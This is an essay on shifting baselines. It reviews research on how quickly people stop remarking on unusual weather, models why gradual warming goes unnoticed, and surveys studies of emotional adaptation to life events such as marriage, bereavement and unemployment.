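So mood does seem to depend on what people are used to. There are two ways to reconcile this with the American result. First, northerners and southerners have had whole lifetimes to adjust to their local climates, with houses and habits to suit, and fifteen years of history may be too short to detect that kind of adjustment. Second, Young and colleagues scored posts about the weather, which partly express surprise, whereas the American mood measure excluded them. Someone can write cheerfully about an unusually warm day in Glasgow and sleep badly that night. The British posts cover a single year, which the researchers say is too short to show how responses change over time.

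Other studies support the American result more strongly for heat than for cold. Wang, Obradovich and Zheng (2020) studied over 400 million posts by 43 million people in China and found that extreme weather worsened mood, with no substantial sign that air conditioning helped in summer. *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries. It found that moderate warming could improve mood in cooler regions, but temperatures above 35 °C worsened it. According to MIT's *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods*, very hot days made posts about 25% more negative in lower-income countries and about 8% more negative in richer ones, so wealth evidently gives only partial protection. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the same team expects heat to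 lower well-being by 2.3% by 2100, even after allowing for adaptation.

Cold has a less consistent effect on mood. *The association of climate-induced stressors on risk of negative sentiment* (2025) analysed 462 million European tweets and found more negative posts in weeks with maximum temperatures above 26.9 °C, but fewer in weeks below about 3 °C. *Decoding the Public's Real-Time Emotional and Cognitive Responses to the Changing Climate* (2025) found that Chinese users of the platform Weibo also wrote more positively about climate change on extremely cold days, perhaps because the cold was a relief after years of rising heat. Those posts were all about climate change, so they are weak evidence about mood in general. But the European result is a problem for the American study, because its estimate of how quickly comment fades comes mainly from cold weeks, and outside the United States the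 effect of temperature on mood is least certain in the cold.

None of these studies traces mood through years of repeated heat as the American one did, so they show that heat still hurts but not whether it hurts less each year. PBS's *Poll shows how extreme heat is changing Americans' lives* describes a 2026 Associated Press and NORC poll that offers a rough check. Americans were more likely than in July 2024 to say that extreme heat had affected their sleep, electricity bills, travel plans and outdoor activities. Because people were asked directly, they could report these effects even if they no longer found the heat surprising enough to mention. The rise could reflect hotter weather, and two years is a short interval, but the poll gives no sign that the effects are wearing off.

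### How secure is the timetable?

The tweets cover 33 months, so Moore and colleagues could not track how comment faded in any one county over five years. They did have long temperature records, so they compared places and seasons with different temperature histories as a substitute for following each one over time. This works if Ash and Birch would have reacted alike with the same history.

The fixed effects rule out many other explanations, but not a county's own seasonal habits where these differ from the rest of the state. Suppose people in a mountain county always post a lot about January snow, and January has cooled more in the lowlands than in the mountains. Mountain people would then seem to comment more because they had less recent experience of cold, when they were only doing what they do every January. The researchers got similar results with other forms of the temperature response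 and other lag structures, which is reassuring about the shape of the curve but doesn't deal with this problem.

Someone who moved from Florida to Minnesota last year also appears in the data with Minnesota's past winters, though they are still used to Florida's. Newcomers like this would normally weaken the estimated effect of past weather, so they are more likely to hide some of the adjustment than to exaggerate it.

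News coverage is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline. Media organizations wrote less than 5% of a sample of the posts, so a drop in their own posting can't explain it. Their influence could be larger if readers post less once newspapers lose interest, as in the ski town. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that it makes little difference to politics, because public attention is short-lived either way. But it matters if five years is used as the speed of renormalization, because that figure may partly reflect how quickly newspapers lose interest.

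The studies of British weather support one step of the inference, that people judge weather by local norms. *A social Beaufort scale to detect high winds* (Weaver, Williams and Arthur, 2021) matched some 84,000 British posts about wind to 135 weather stations. The wind speeds people posted about differed greatly between stations. Dividing each speed by the station's average made the stations' curves nearly coincide, and people everywhere posted in winds that averaged about 1.3 times the local norm. Some of this agreement would appear however people behaved, because dividing by the average also makes the stations' own wind records more alike. But if people had responded to absolute speed, those in calm places would have posted only when the wind was several times its usual speed, and their curve would have differed from the others.

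A wind that people in London would call a gale can therefore pass without comment in north-west Scotland. The Ash and Birch comparison relies on this, and it also fits Helson's idea that people respond to the ratio between a condition and what they are used to. It doesn't show how quickly people adjust, because Weaver and colleagues had 20 months of data and compared only places, though they suspected that a high wind today might count as a light breeze in future.

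### Are floods and storms different?

All of this concerns average temperatures. Moore and colleagues thought storms, droughts, wildfires and floods might be harder to get used to, because they do more damage and attract more attention. Later evidence is mixed.

Moore and Obradovich found weak evidence that people post less about coastal flooding when it recurs. A minor flood drew more posts when the previous one was long ago than when it was recent. They couldn't tell whether residents had stopped being surprised or had learned to park elsewhere, and they had no measure of mood to help separate the two. Their list of flood words also picked up unrelated posts, and when they read 3,305 of the matches from three counties, 64% had nothing to do with coastal floods. These errors didn't vary with the height of the tide, so they shouldn't affect the flood thresholds much, but they make the weak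 evidence for a drop in posts harder to trust.

Young and colleagues cite a survey of managers at large American transit agencies as evidence that extreme events become less notable as they become more frequent, but the survey's findings are more complicated. The managers took more notice of hazards that arrive quickly, affect a wide area and are likely to return. There were signs that they had begun to treat such events as normal when the events were frequent and only moderately severe. Slow hazards such as extreme heat drew little response in the first place.

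The harm an event does may matter more than whether it counts as a disaster. According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026), California residents who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake with little damage tended to assume that later threats would be limited too. They drew a false lesson from experience, which people can do after a single event. This differs from a baseline that moves because conditions have become common, which takes years of similar weather.

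*Twitter analysis shows users in states affected by hurricanes discuss climate change* (2023), a press release on a study by Maddalena Torricelli and colleagues, reports that people in affected areas discussed climate change up to 200% more often just after a major hurricane. The level was back to normal after two months. That is how long people keep talking about one event, whereas the five years for temperature is how long an event has to keep recurring before people stop remarking on it. The two-month figure therefore doesn't show how quickly people get used to hurricanes. To measure that, we would need to know whether the tenth hurricane draws a smaller surge than the first.

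### Does silence change what people believe?

Someone can stop posting about the heat and still believe that the climate is changing. Moore and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two by comparing belief in climate change across counties. Belief was higher where recent temperatures were high relative to the moving baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s and for differences between states. This suggests that beliefs respond partly to how surprising recent temperatures are, so the effect of warm weather on belief would weaken as the baseline moved. But this is a single comparison, and they describe it as an initial result.

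Americans became more worried about climate change over the period of the tweets, even as comment on unusual temperatures faded. Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia* (2019) cites surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication in which the share of Americans worried about climate change rose by 16 percentage points in the five years after 2013, to nearly 70%. Among conservative Republicans it rose from 14% to 32%. In the same article, Peter Howe, a geographer at Utah State University, said that the fading of comment was real, but that people in 89 countries in his surveys could tell when overall temperatures were rising. He added that beliefs also shape what people think they have experienced, and that in the United States these beliefs follow party politics more closely than anything else. Moore said only that experience of weather alone was not going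 to convince people.

*Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026), a working paper, tests this more directly. It uses a panel survey of British households, so a change in who was answering can't explain the results. It identifies the most extreme days in each small neighbourhood, relative to the previous 30 years in the same place and month. For example, South Harris in Scotland reached 25.6 °C on 27 May 2012, when the May average was 11.7 °C. Interviews took place throughout the year, so some people happened to answer just after a very hot spell and others did not.

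People who had just been through extreme heat were more concerned about climate change, by about 3% of the average score, but the difference disappeared within two to three months. Sansone also compared answers given about six years apart. Concern generally rose over this period, but it rose by about 2 points less, on a scale of 0 to 100, among the people most exposed to hot spells. The more hot spells people had been through, the less their concern rose.

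Renormalization probably doesn't explain why concern grew more slowly among people exposed to the hot spells. The hot spells averaged about seven standard deviations above the local norm, so a baseline that had risen by a degree or two would hardly disguise them. And if people had just stopped noticing the heat, their concern should have grown as fast as everyone else's. Sansone suggests that some people interpret repeated heat in a reassuring way because the alternative is alarming. The shortfall was largest among people who had been more worried to begin with and among homeowners, who have more to lose. The survey didn't measure this reasoning directly, so it remains a plausible guess. The shortfall was also only 2 points, and rising concern across the country outweighed it.

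Record temperatures can counteract people's short memory for weather. *Experiencing record-breaking heat days affects perception of weather trends* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2023) describes University of Pennsylvania research which found that people who had been through a record-breaking hot day in their area were more likely to think that temperatures were increasing. A record compares a day with every year since measurements began, which no resident could do from memory, so people have to learn of it from the news. Editors who lose interest in heat may therefore cause people to stop remarking on it sooner, but they can also give readers a baseline far longer than eight years whenever they report that a day was the hottest ever measured.

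## Why is gradual change missed when sudden change is noticed?

Moore and colleagues predicted that Americans would notice little of a century's warming. The reason is arithmetic, and it applies to any condition that people judge against their recent past. Call the difference between present conditions and the baseline the gap. If the baseline is a weighted average of past years, then:

gap = this year's value − (w₁ × value 1 year ago + w₂ × value 2 years ago + …)

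The simplest version of the window suggested by the Twitter data gives a weight of one-seventh to each year from two to eight years ago. Its mean lag is 5 years, slightly longer than that of the estimated weights.

### One jump or many small steps

Suppose the ski town's winters warm by 3 °C in a single year and stay there.

| Years since the jump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
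| Rise in temperature (°C) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rise in baseline (°C) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Gap (°C) | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gap equals the jump multiplied by the share of the weight that still falls on years before the jump. In year 5, four of the seven winters in the window are warm, so three-sevenths of the 3 °C remains, or about 1.3 °C. By year 8 all seven winters are warm and the gap is zero.

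Now suppose the winters warm steadily by r degrees a year. The winter k years ago was colder than this one by r × k. Averaging those differences over the window gives r times the average k, which is the mean lag:

gap = r × mean lag

This holds however the weights are spread, and the gap stops growing once the rise has lasted longer than the window. If the town's winters warm by 0.03 °C a year, they come to feel 0.15 °C warmer than normal and stay that way. After 50 years they are 1.5 °C warmer than at the start, but the baseline has risen by 1.35 °C.

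In this model, slow change produces as much total surprise as sudden change. The gaps in the table add up to 15 degree-years. A rise of 0.03 °C a year, which takes a century to reach 3 °C, has a gap of 0.15 °C for about 100 years, and that also adds up to 15. The slow rise is equivalent to a hundred small jumps, each of which fades in eight years, so only the timing of the surprise differs.

So a moving baseline can't by itself explain why people miss gradual change. People must also be ignoring small differences from their baseline. Suppose residents notice a winter only if it is at least 1 °C warmer than their baseline (an invented threshold). They would notice six winters in a row after the 3 °C jump but none during the slow rise, although both end at the same temperature.

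With a threshold of 1 °C and a mean lag of five years, people would notice a steady rise once it reached 0.2 °C a year (1 ÷ 5). ScienceBlog reports that the world has recently been warming by 0.35 °C per decade, so warming would have to be nearly six times as fast for people to notice it. Someone with a longer memory, whose baseline was the average of the past 30 years, would have a mean lag of 15.5 years and would notice a slower rise, of about 0.065 °C a year.

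A change that is fast relative to the lag stays noticeable for as long as it continues, so the pace at which people hand decisions to AI matters as well as the total. Once a fast change stops, it takes only the eight years shown in the table to seem normal.

Winters also vary from year to year. If they typically differ from their average by 1 °C, some will cross the threshold by chance, and the baseline will vary slightly because it averages only seven winters. In a stable climate, about 18% of winters would then seem unusually warm to residents. With steady warming of 0.03 °C a year, about 21% would seem unusually warm and about 14% unusually cold. Few people could notice that difference from a stable climate over a lifetime. The first winter after a 3 °C jump would cross the threshold 97% of the time.

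Writers often illustrate this with the false story that a frog jumps out of boiling water but sits still in a slowly heated pan until it dies. Moore and colleagues use the image for their own result, while calling it apocryphal. A few German experiments in the 1870s seemed to support the story, with extremely slow heating, but modern biologists report that a frog becomes more and more active as the water warms and gets out if it can. In a 2018 test with bullfrogs in a dry container, every normally hydrated animal left when its body reached about 36 °C, whether the heating was faster or slower. Those frogs seem to have had a fixed limit, which people lack when they judge the weather by recent years.

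### A lake that freezes or doesn't

Some gradual changes cross a natural threshold that people notice. Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating and ice hockey, but by 2020 it had failed to freeze for several winters in a row. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of their project on Springer Nature Communities, describes how Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, learned from old newspapers and conversations with long-term residents that people felt this as a loss. They felt this effect of climate change even though the town had no floods or wildfires.

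*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a yes-or-no record makes a slow trend easier to see. The researchers told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Half of the graphs plotted the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half marked whether the lake froze each winter over the same period. The researchers generated the two series to have equally strong trends. Each participant saw one graph and rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

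People who saw the lake record gave higher ratings, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the averages as 7.5 and 6.6 points. With real records from five Northern Hemisphere lakes, which 235 people saw, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph contained no temperatures.

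In follow-up experiments, the researchers asked 398 people whether the pattern changed at some point. SciComm Bites reports that 73% of those who saw the lake record said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. People who perceived a change point rated the impact higher, whichever graph they saw. Both trends were gradual, so the researchers call the sudden shift an illusion.

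That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. People who already thought the impact was large may have been more likely to see a break in the graph. A frozen lake also means something to people that an average temperature doesn't, and Springer Nature Communities lists emotional connection and reduced mental effort as other possible causes. *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, a later essay by Dubey, one of the researchers, attributes the effect to crossing a threshold, where something that used to happen no longer does.

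A threshold can greatly amplify a trend. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below 0 °C, and winters vary by about 1 °C as before. If the average climbs from −0.75 °C to 0.75 °C over 50 years, the chance of a freeze falls from 77% to 23%, even though the 1.5 °C rise is smaller than the difference between many neighbouring winters.

But the participants saw 80 winters at a glance, while people who live beside a lake see one a year, and their sense of how often it normally freezes can shift too. Over the mean lag of five years, the invented lake's chance of freezing falls by at most about six percentage points, too little for anyone to detect from the shore. The experiments are strong evidence about how to present a long record to people who don't already know it. They are weaker evidence about whether residents would notice the change unaided, though the regret in Princeton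 suggests that some do when the loss is complete.

Heat records offer a test outside the laboratory, because a day either breaks the record or doesn't. For *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, the research behind the University of Pennsylvania finding, Hyde and Albarracín (2023) counted the days in 2022 when each American county was hotter than it had ever been on that calendar date. These counts depend a lot on luck. In Philadelphia, three days at 100 °F would break no daily records in the first week of July but three in the last week. So counties with similar heat could have very different numbers of records.

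Record days had little effect on what people believed. The researchers asked 1,605 people how excessive heat in 2022 compared with previous years. After allowing for average temperature and the number of very hot days, each record day changed the answer by 0.008 points on a five-point scale. About 16 record days would equal the difference between a Democrat and an independent. Records had no significant effect on belief in climate change.

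### How long does a shock hold attention?

In the jump model, residents keep noticing for six winters. Measured attention to single disasters fades much faster. Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *Hurricanes and hashtags*, counted hashtags naming each Atlantic hurricane in about a tenth of all English-language tweets from 2009 to 2019. A storm typically took one to four days to draw 90% of the attention it would get in a year. Hurricane Harvey, which drew the most attention in total, took 15 days. Hurricane Irene, which did some $14 billion of damage in 2011, reached 99% in 12 days.

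Hurricane Maria, which killed more than 3,000 people after striking Puerto Rico in 2017, took 175 days to reach the 90% mark. Daily use of its hashtag peaked at less than a fifth of the level for Harvey or Irma, perhaps partly because the storm knocked out 95% of the island's mobile phone towers. People were still using the hashtag at fairly high rates a year later because the crisis on the island continued. A low peak also delays the 90% mark, so 175 days doesn't mean the world was paying close attention for six months.

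Attention to the broader problem lasts somewhat longer. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (Torricelli, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2023), the source of the two-month figure, compared posts about climate change before and after 18 hurricanes. Posts in the affected states rose by about 80% on average in the first three weeks; the 200% in the press release applied only to the most damaging storms. After eight weeks, the increase was comparable to that in unaffected places and around randomly chosen dates. Posts in the affected states were still about 40% above their starting level at three months, but only about 2% of posts carried a location, and for many storms the count was a few dozen in a month. The timing of the return to normal is therefore less precise than "two months" suggests.

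This fading limits what a shock can achieve, though it isn't renormalization, because the storm has passed. Moore and colleagues cite political science research finding that policy tends to advance during short "windows of opportunity" when the public is paying attention. A sudden change opens such a window, but on this evidence it may close within weeks, long before people's baselines have adjusted. A change that stays below the threshold doesn't open a window.

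### Forgetting, and never having known

A population's baseline can also shift when older people die and are replaced by younger people who never knew the earlier conditions. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measured losses from the fish stocks at the start of their own careers, and so left out earlier losses. Later researchers call this generational amnesia, and use personal amnesia for people who lived through a change but came to think that things had always been as they are now.

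Moore and colleagues describe the adjustment they measured as much faster than generational turnover. Suppose a town's adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, and each keeps for life the baseline they had at 18. Twenty years after a jump, a third of the adults have the new baseline, and after 30 years half do. If baselines instead follow the two-to-eight-year window, everyone's has moved more than halfway by year five.

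Slow warming separates the two kinds of baseline just as clearly. If people's baselines were fixed at 18, they would be on average 30 years out of date in this town, so with warming of 0.03 °C a year, winters would feel 0.9 °C too warm on average. The difference would grow with age, from zero for an 18-year-old to 1.8 °C for a 78-year-old. If everyone judged by the past few years, winters would feel 0.15 °C too warm at every age.

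Researchers can use that difference as a test, provided they know what the earlier conditions were. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) describes a test that Sarah Papworth and colleagues ran in Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. They asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds in the village in 2006 and 20 years earlier, and compared their answers with the correct ones. The wood pigeon and the starling were in the top three in both years, but the blackbird had replaced the feral pigeon. The residents also said whether four familiar species had become more or less common.

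Older people were better than younger people at naming the birds of 20 years before. Both groups were equally good at naming present ones, so the older people did not simply know more about birds. They were also more accurate about whether numbers of house sparrows, starlings and wood pigeons had risen or fallen, though not blue tits. This pattern fits generational amnesia. There were signs of personal amnesia too, because people who thought nothing had changed were more likely to name birds that are common now when describing the past.

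Fifty people in one village is a small sample, and a single survey can't show when in those 20 years people forgot. Other studies give the generational result some support. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* reports evidence of it from large online questionnaires about ten British bird species, and *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities* reports shifting baselines in how Chinese fishing communities perceive the decline of local species.

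The older villagers also complicate the idea that people forget the past within eight years. When a researcher asked, many could recall roughly which birds had been common two decades earlier. People who no longer remark on warm winters may likewise remember that winters used to be colder. The standard people use without prompting changes within a few years, but they can remember earlier conditions for the rest of their lives.

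That leaves room for a remedy within a generation, but not after it. E. J. Milner-Gulland, one of the bird researchers, suggested to Imperial College London that younger people talk to older ones about what the area was like, or look at historical accounts and old photographs. Conservationists already use residents' recollections where nobody has monitored wildlife, but Milner-Gulland cautioned that time can warp those memories and that nothing replaces independent, long-term monitoring. Papworth expected the village to lose all knowledge of the earlier birds within a couple more generations if the trend continued.

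## How long do people take to adjust emotionally to changes in their lives?

Unusual heat and cold kept lowering Americans' mood after people had stopped remarking on them. Psychologists and economists have a longer record of how people adjust to changes in their own lives, such as a wedding, the death of a spouse, or the loss of a job. Much of it comes from Germany, where interviewers have returned to the same households every year since 1984 to ask people how satisfied they are with life. Researchers can see how far each person's answer moves after an event and when it returns to its earlier level. It returns within a year or two after some events, but after others it still hadn't returned when the data ended.

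According to the textbook chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026), the dominant view for decades was that life circumstances make no lasting difference to well-being because people adjust to them so quickly.

### The hedonic treadmill

That view goes back to Brickman and Campbell's 1971 paper, which extended Helson's theory from weights and colours to pleasure. Luhmann and Intelisano set out the argument in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (2018). A pay rise pleases people because it is better than what they are used to. Each month at the higher salary raises the level they are used to, until the salary feels neutral and only another rise will please them. People therefore have to keep gaining to feel as good as before, like someone walking on a treadmill.

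Brickman and Campbell thought that people also compare their lives with other people's, and that this comparison has a particularly strong effect. A pay rise that still leaves someone earning less than their co-workers may give no pleasure at all. If happiness depends on a low standard, they wrote, "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", and who remembers it now and then. They also thought that governments could not make a population happier for long, since people would adjust to any improvement. The economist Richard Easterlin seemed to confirm this in 1974, when he reported that national happiness had stayed flat while incomes rose.

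### The lottery winners and the accident victims

In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea on people whose lives had changed suddenly. They asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people with no such change how happy they were, on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96.

The winners and accident victims were more than a point apart on a five-point scale, although people often summarise the result as the two groups ending up equally happy. The accident victims were also well below the comparison group. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated that gap as 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. They add that later reviews of people with spinal cord injuries also found moderate to large gaps, but that the studies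 often appeared in rehabilitation journals, which psychologists writing about adaptation rarely cited.

The accident victims scored above the middle of the scale and were happier than outsiders would have guessed. Diener and colleagues point out that this is better evidence that outsiders guess poorly than that the victims recovered.

The winners' result is weak for a different reason. Comparing two groups of 22 can reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly 0.85 standard deviations, so the study would probably have missed a moderate lasting gain. The study also had no happiness ratings from before the win or the accident. If people who have serious accidents tend to be active and outgoing, they may have been happier than average beforehand, and their real loss would be bigger than the 0.86-point gap between them and the comparison group.

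*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, has far better evidence on lottery winners. They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players, so chance determined who got the money. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

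### How to follow people through an event

Without earlier happiness ratings, nobody can tell a person who has recovered from one who was always that happy. The German panel has such ratings for hundreds of people who happened to lose a spouse during the study, because it interviews thousands of respondents over many years.

Researchers in this field use "baseline" to mean how people rated their own lives before the event. "Earlier level" is a clearer name, because "baseline" could be mistaken for the standard people compare conditions with.

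In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues analysed twenty years of life satisfaction ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. They estimated a separate effect for each year since an event. For example, if a man has a job when he is interviewed in 1990 but is out of work at the next three yearly interviews, his ratings from 1991, 1992 and 1993 count towards the effects of the first, second and third years of unemployment. The regression also has a fixed effect for each person. If people adjust to unemployment, the effects should shrink towards zero over the three years instead of staying about equal.

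They then did the same for the years before each event, which they call leads. Life satisfaction often starts to change before the event. Men's satisfaction rose as early as three years before they married, and fell for at least four years before a divorce. Women's fell by about half a point in the year before their husbands died, probably in many cases because the husband was already ill. A study that treated the year before the event as normal would therefore measure recovery against the wrong level.

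Like other studies with fixed effects for each year, this one can't detect an adjustment that everyone makes together. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003), an earlier analysis of the same panel by Lucas, Clark and colleagues, can't either, because it subtracted each group's yearly average from every answer. East Germans' satisfaction was highest in 1990, just after the Berlin Wall fell, and lowest in 1991, and then rose slightly until 1998. Subtracting the averages kept these changes from distorting the results for people who married in those years, but it also removed evidence of how a whole population responded to a changed society.

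### Marriage and the death of a spouse

Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of the panel, with more than 24,000 people, to study the 1,761 who married during that time and stayed married. These people were about 0.28 points more satisfied than average well before the wedding, so part of the usual gap between married and single people exists before marriage. They gained another 0.23 points in the years around the wedding. In later years, their average gain over their pre-wedding level was indistinguishable from zero.

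In Clark and colleagues' year-by-year figures, the gain from marriage is gone by the third year, while a smooth curve that Lucas and colleagues fitted takes about five years to return to the earlier level. The year-by-year figures are probably the better guide to timing, because a smooth curve tends to spread a quick fall over several years.

People's responses to marriage varied widely, and about as many ended up happier as ended up less happy. Someone who began with average satisfaction and whose change was one standard deviation above the average change would have moved from the 45th percentile to the 75th, while someone whose change was one standard deviation below it would have dropped to the 23rd. Lucas and colleagues concluded that many people settle at a new level of satisfaction instead of returning to their old one. Doré and Bolger (2018), in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes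 in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, similarly described responses to divorce, unemployment and the loss of a spouse as varying continuously around an average path, rather than falling into a few types.

Clark and colleagues found that the death of a spouse had the largest immediate effect of any event they studied, a drop of about one point for both men and women. The effect mostly faded within two years, and they concluded that adaptation was complete. Lucas and colleagues found a slower recovery among 513 widows and widowers from the same panel. In their fitted curve, half of the initial loss is gone after about two and a half years, and people come closest to their earlier level in the eighth year, still 0.15 points below it.

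Part of this disagreement seems to come from what each study counted as normal. Clark and colleagues' regressions include a term for being married, worth about 0.19 points in the one regression they print in full. So a widow whose score returns to zero is as satisfied as if she had never married, but about 0.19 points less satisfied than when she was married. That is close to the shortfall Lucas and colleagues found. This difference in baseline doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because women widowed for five years or more scored 0.32 above zero in Clark and colleagues' data. The eighth year is also less exact than it sounds, because Lucas and colleagues fitted a parabola, which has to bend back down after its peak. Their curve therefore can't show whether the last 0.15 points would ever return.

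Studies of divorce also disagree. Clark and colleagues found that people adapted completely almost at once, and that those who had divorced five or more years earlier were more satisfied than at baseline. Yet *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* lists divorce among the events with lasting effects, based on another analysis of the German panel. Satisfaction falls for years before a divorce, so the result depends heavily on which earlier years are used as the baseline.

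### Unemployment and disability

Clark and colleagues found that satisfaction recovered after five kinds of event, but that men's did not recover after unemployment. Men in their first year of unemployment were 0.76 points less satisfied than people outside the labour force, while employed men were 0.23 points more satisfied. The drop from working to unemployment was therefore about one point, as large as the drop after a spouse's death, and it was just as large in the fifth year of unemployment. Women recovered somewhat after four years.

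The data include 1,089 men in their first year of unemployment but only 78 in their fourth, so the estimates for later years are imprecise. They also apply only to people who were still unemployed. Clark and colleagues excluded the boost from finding a new job because they wanted to know whether people get used to unemployment itself.

In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and the same colleagues used the 15-year data to study people who lost their jobs and later found work. Their satisfaction dropped sharply and then partly recovered, but on average it stayed below its earlier level even after they had new jobs. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to another spell, which suggests they had not got used to it.

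A newer German analysis has more optimistic results. PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* quotes its researchers as finding "relatively small and transient decreases" after unemployment, with larger ones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when unemployment in Germany was much higher. The researchers suggest people now find new work more easily. Much of the older studies' data comes from the years of high unemployment, so their results may reflect the German labour market as much as human nature.

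The evidence on disability, like the older evidence on unemployment, suggests that people often don't fully adjust. Diener and colleagues describe an analysis by Lucas of two national panels that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, which would be close to two points on the German scale, and recovered very little over time. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), by Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, estimated from British data that people recover more, about 30% to 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability is. Severity probably explains some of the difference, since Lucas's figure is for total disability, the worst case.

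### How long each event takes

The table gives the average time for satisfaction to return to its earlier level, unless it says otherwise.

| Event | Time to return | How complete | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage | By the third year, or about 5 years | Complete on average, with wide differences between people | Clark and colleagues; Lucas and colleagues |
| Divorce | Within a year, after falling for years beforehand | Complete, though other studies find a lasting loss | Clark and colleagues |
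| Death of a spouse | About 2 years, or about 8 | Complete, or 0.15 points short | Clark and colleagues; Lucas and colleagues |
| Birth of a child | Initial gain gone by the second year | Below the earlier level until about the fifth year | Clark and colleagues |
| Layoff, apart from any unemployment that follows | 1 year for women, 2 for men | Complete | Clark and colleagues |
| Unemployment, while it lasts | None within 5 years for men; after 4 years for women | Little for men, some for women | Clark and colleagues |
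| Unemployment, after finding a new job | Not reached | Partial | *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* |
| Total disability | None in about 7 years | Very little | Diener and colleagues |
| Disability of varying severity | Not reached | 30% to 50% of the loss | Oswald and Powdthavee |
| Large lottery win | None in over a decade | The gain persists | Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini |

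After the birth of a child, women's life satisfaction rose by 0.18 points in the first year, while men's showed no significant gain. Both then fell below their earlier level for several years before drifting back. Clark and colleagues call this full adaptation because the long-run effect is near zero, but that label leaves out the years of lower satisfaction.

All of these times also assume that a person means the same thing by "7 out of 10" before and after the event.

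### Judging one's life and feeling good today

Most of the panel evidence is about life satisfaction, people's judgement of how their life is going, and mood may adjust at a different pace. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people and eight events: marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, re-employment, retirement and moving home. Most events affected people's judgements of their lives more strongly than their feelings, and more consistently across samples.

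They also found that the desirability of an event did not explain how much it affected people. A hedonic treadmill that cancels the effects of good and bad events alike would not predict such large differences between events, and neither would the common-sense idea that good events help and bad ones hurt. In their review, Luhmann and Intelisano add that the two measures change in opposite directions after childbirth, and that people's ratings vary most in the first few months after an event.

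Mood can recover within weeks when an event affects people from a distance. Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, scored the mood of tweets from ten countries outside Ukraine around the time of the first COVID-19 lockdowns and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They report that happiness returned to its earlier level in the second week after the lockdowns began and the third week after the invasion.

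Greyling and Rossouw compared each week with the week of the shock. Tweets were happier in the second week of lockdown than in the first, which shows that recovery had begun but not that it was complete. The comparison also stopped four weeks after each event. The tweets about Ukraine came from people whose own circumstances had changed little, so a quick recovery there is more like readers moving on from the news than getting used to a war. Greyling and Rossouw also cite a study of people living through war. Across 44 countries in civil conflict, average happiness fell when the number of victims rose but depended less on how high the number already was, so people seemed to adjust partly.

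### The case for a set point

Some psychologists believe that each person has a set point, a level of happiness they tend to return to, and that genes largely determine it. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen made the best-known case for this in a 1996 study of twins, suggesting that "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". They estimated that 80% of the stable part of a person's well-being is heritable, and found that a twin's happiness predicted a person's own better than income or marital status did.

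The comparison with height undermines their argument. Height is highly heritable, yet average heights rose a great deal during the twentieth century as diets and health improved. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in their present surroundings that genes account for, and it does not limit what a change in those surroundings can do. Luhmann and Intelisano make a similar point, and note that even identical twins usually differ in well-being, so a set point would be better described as a range than a single value.

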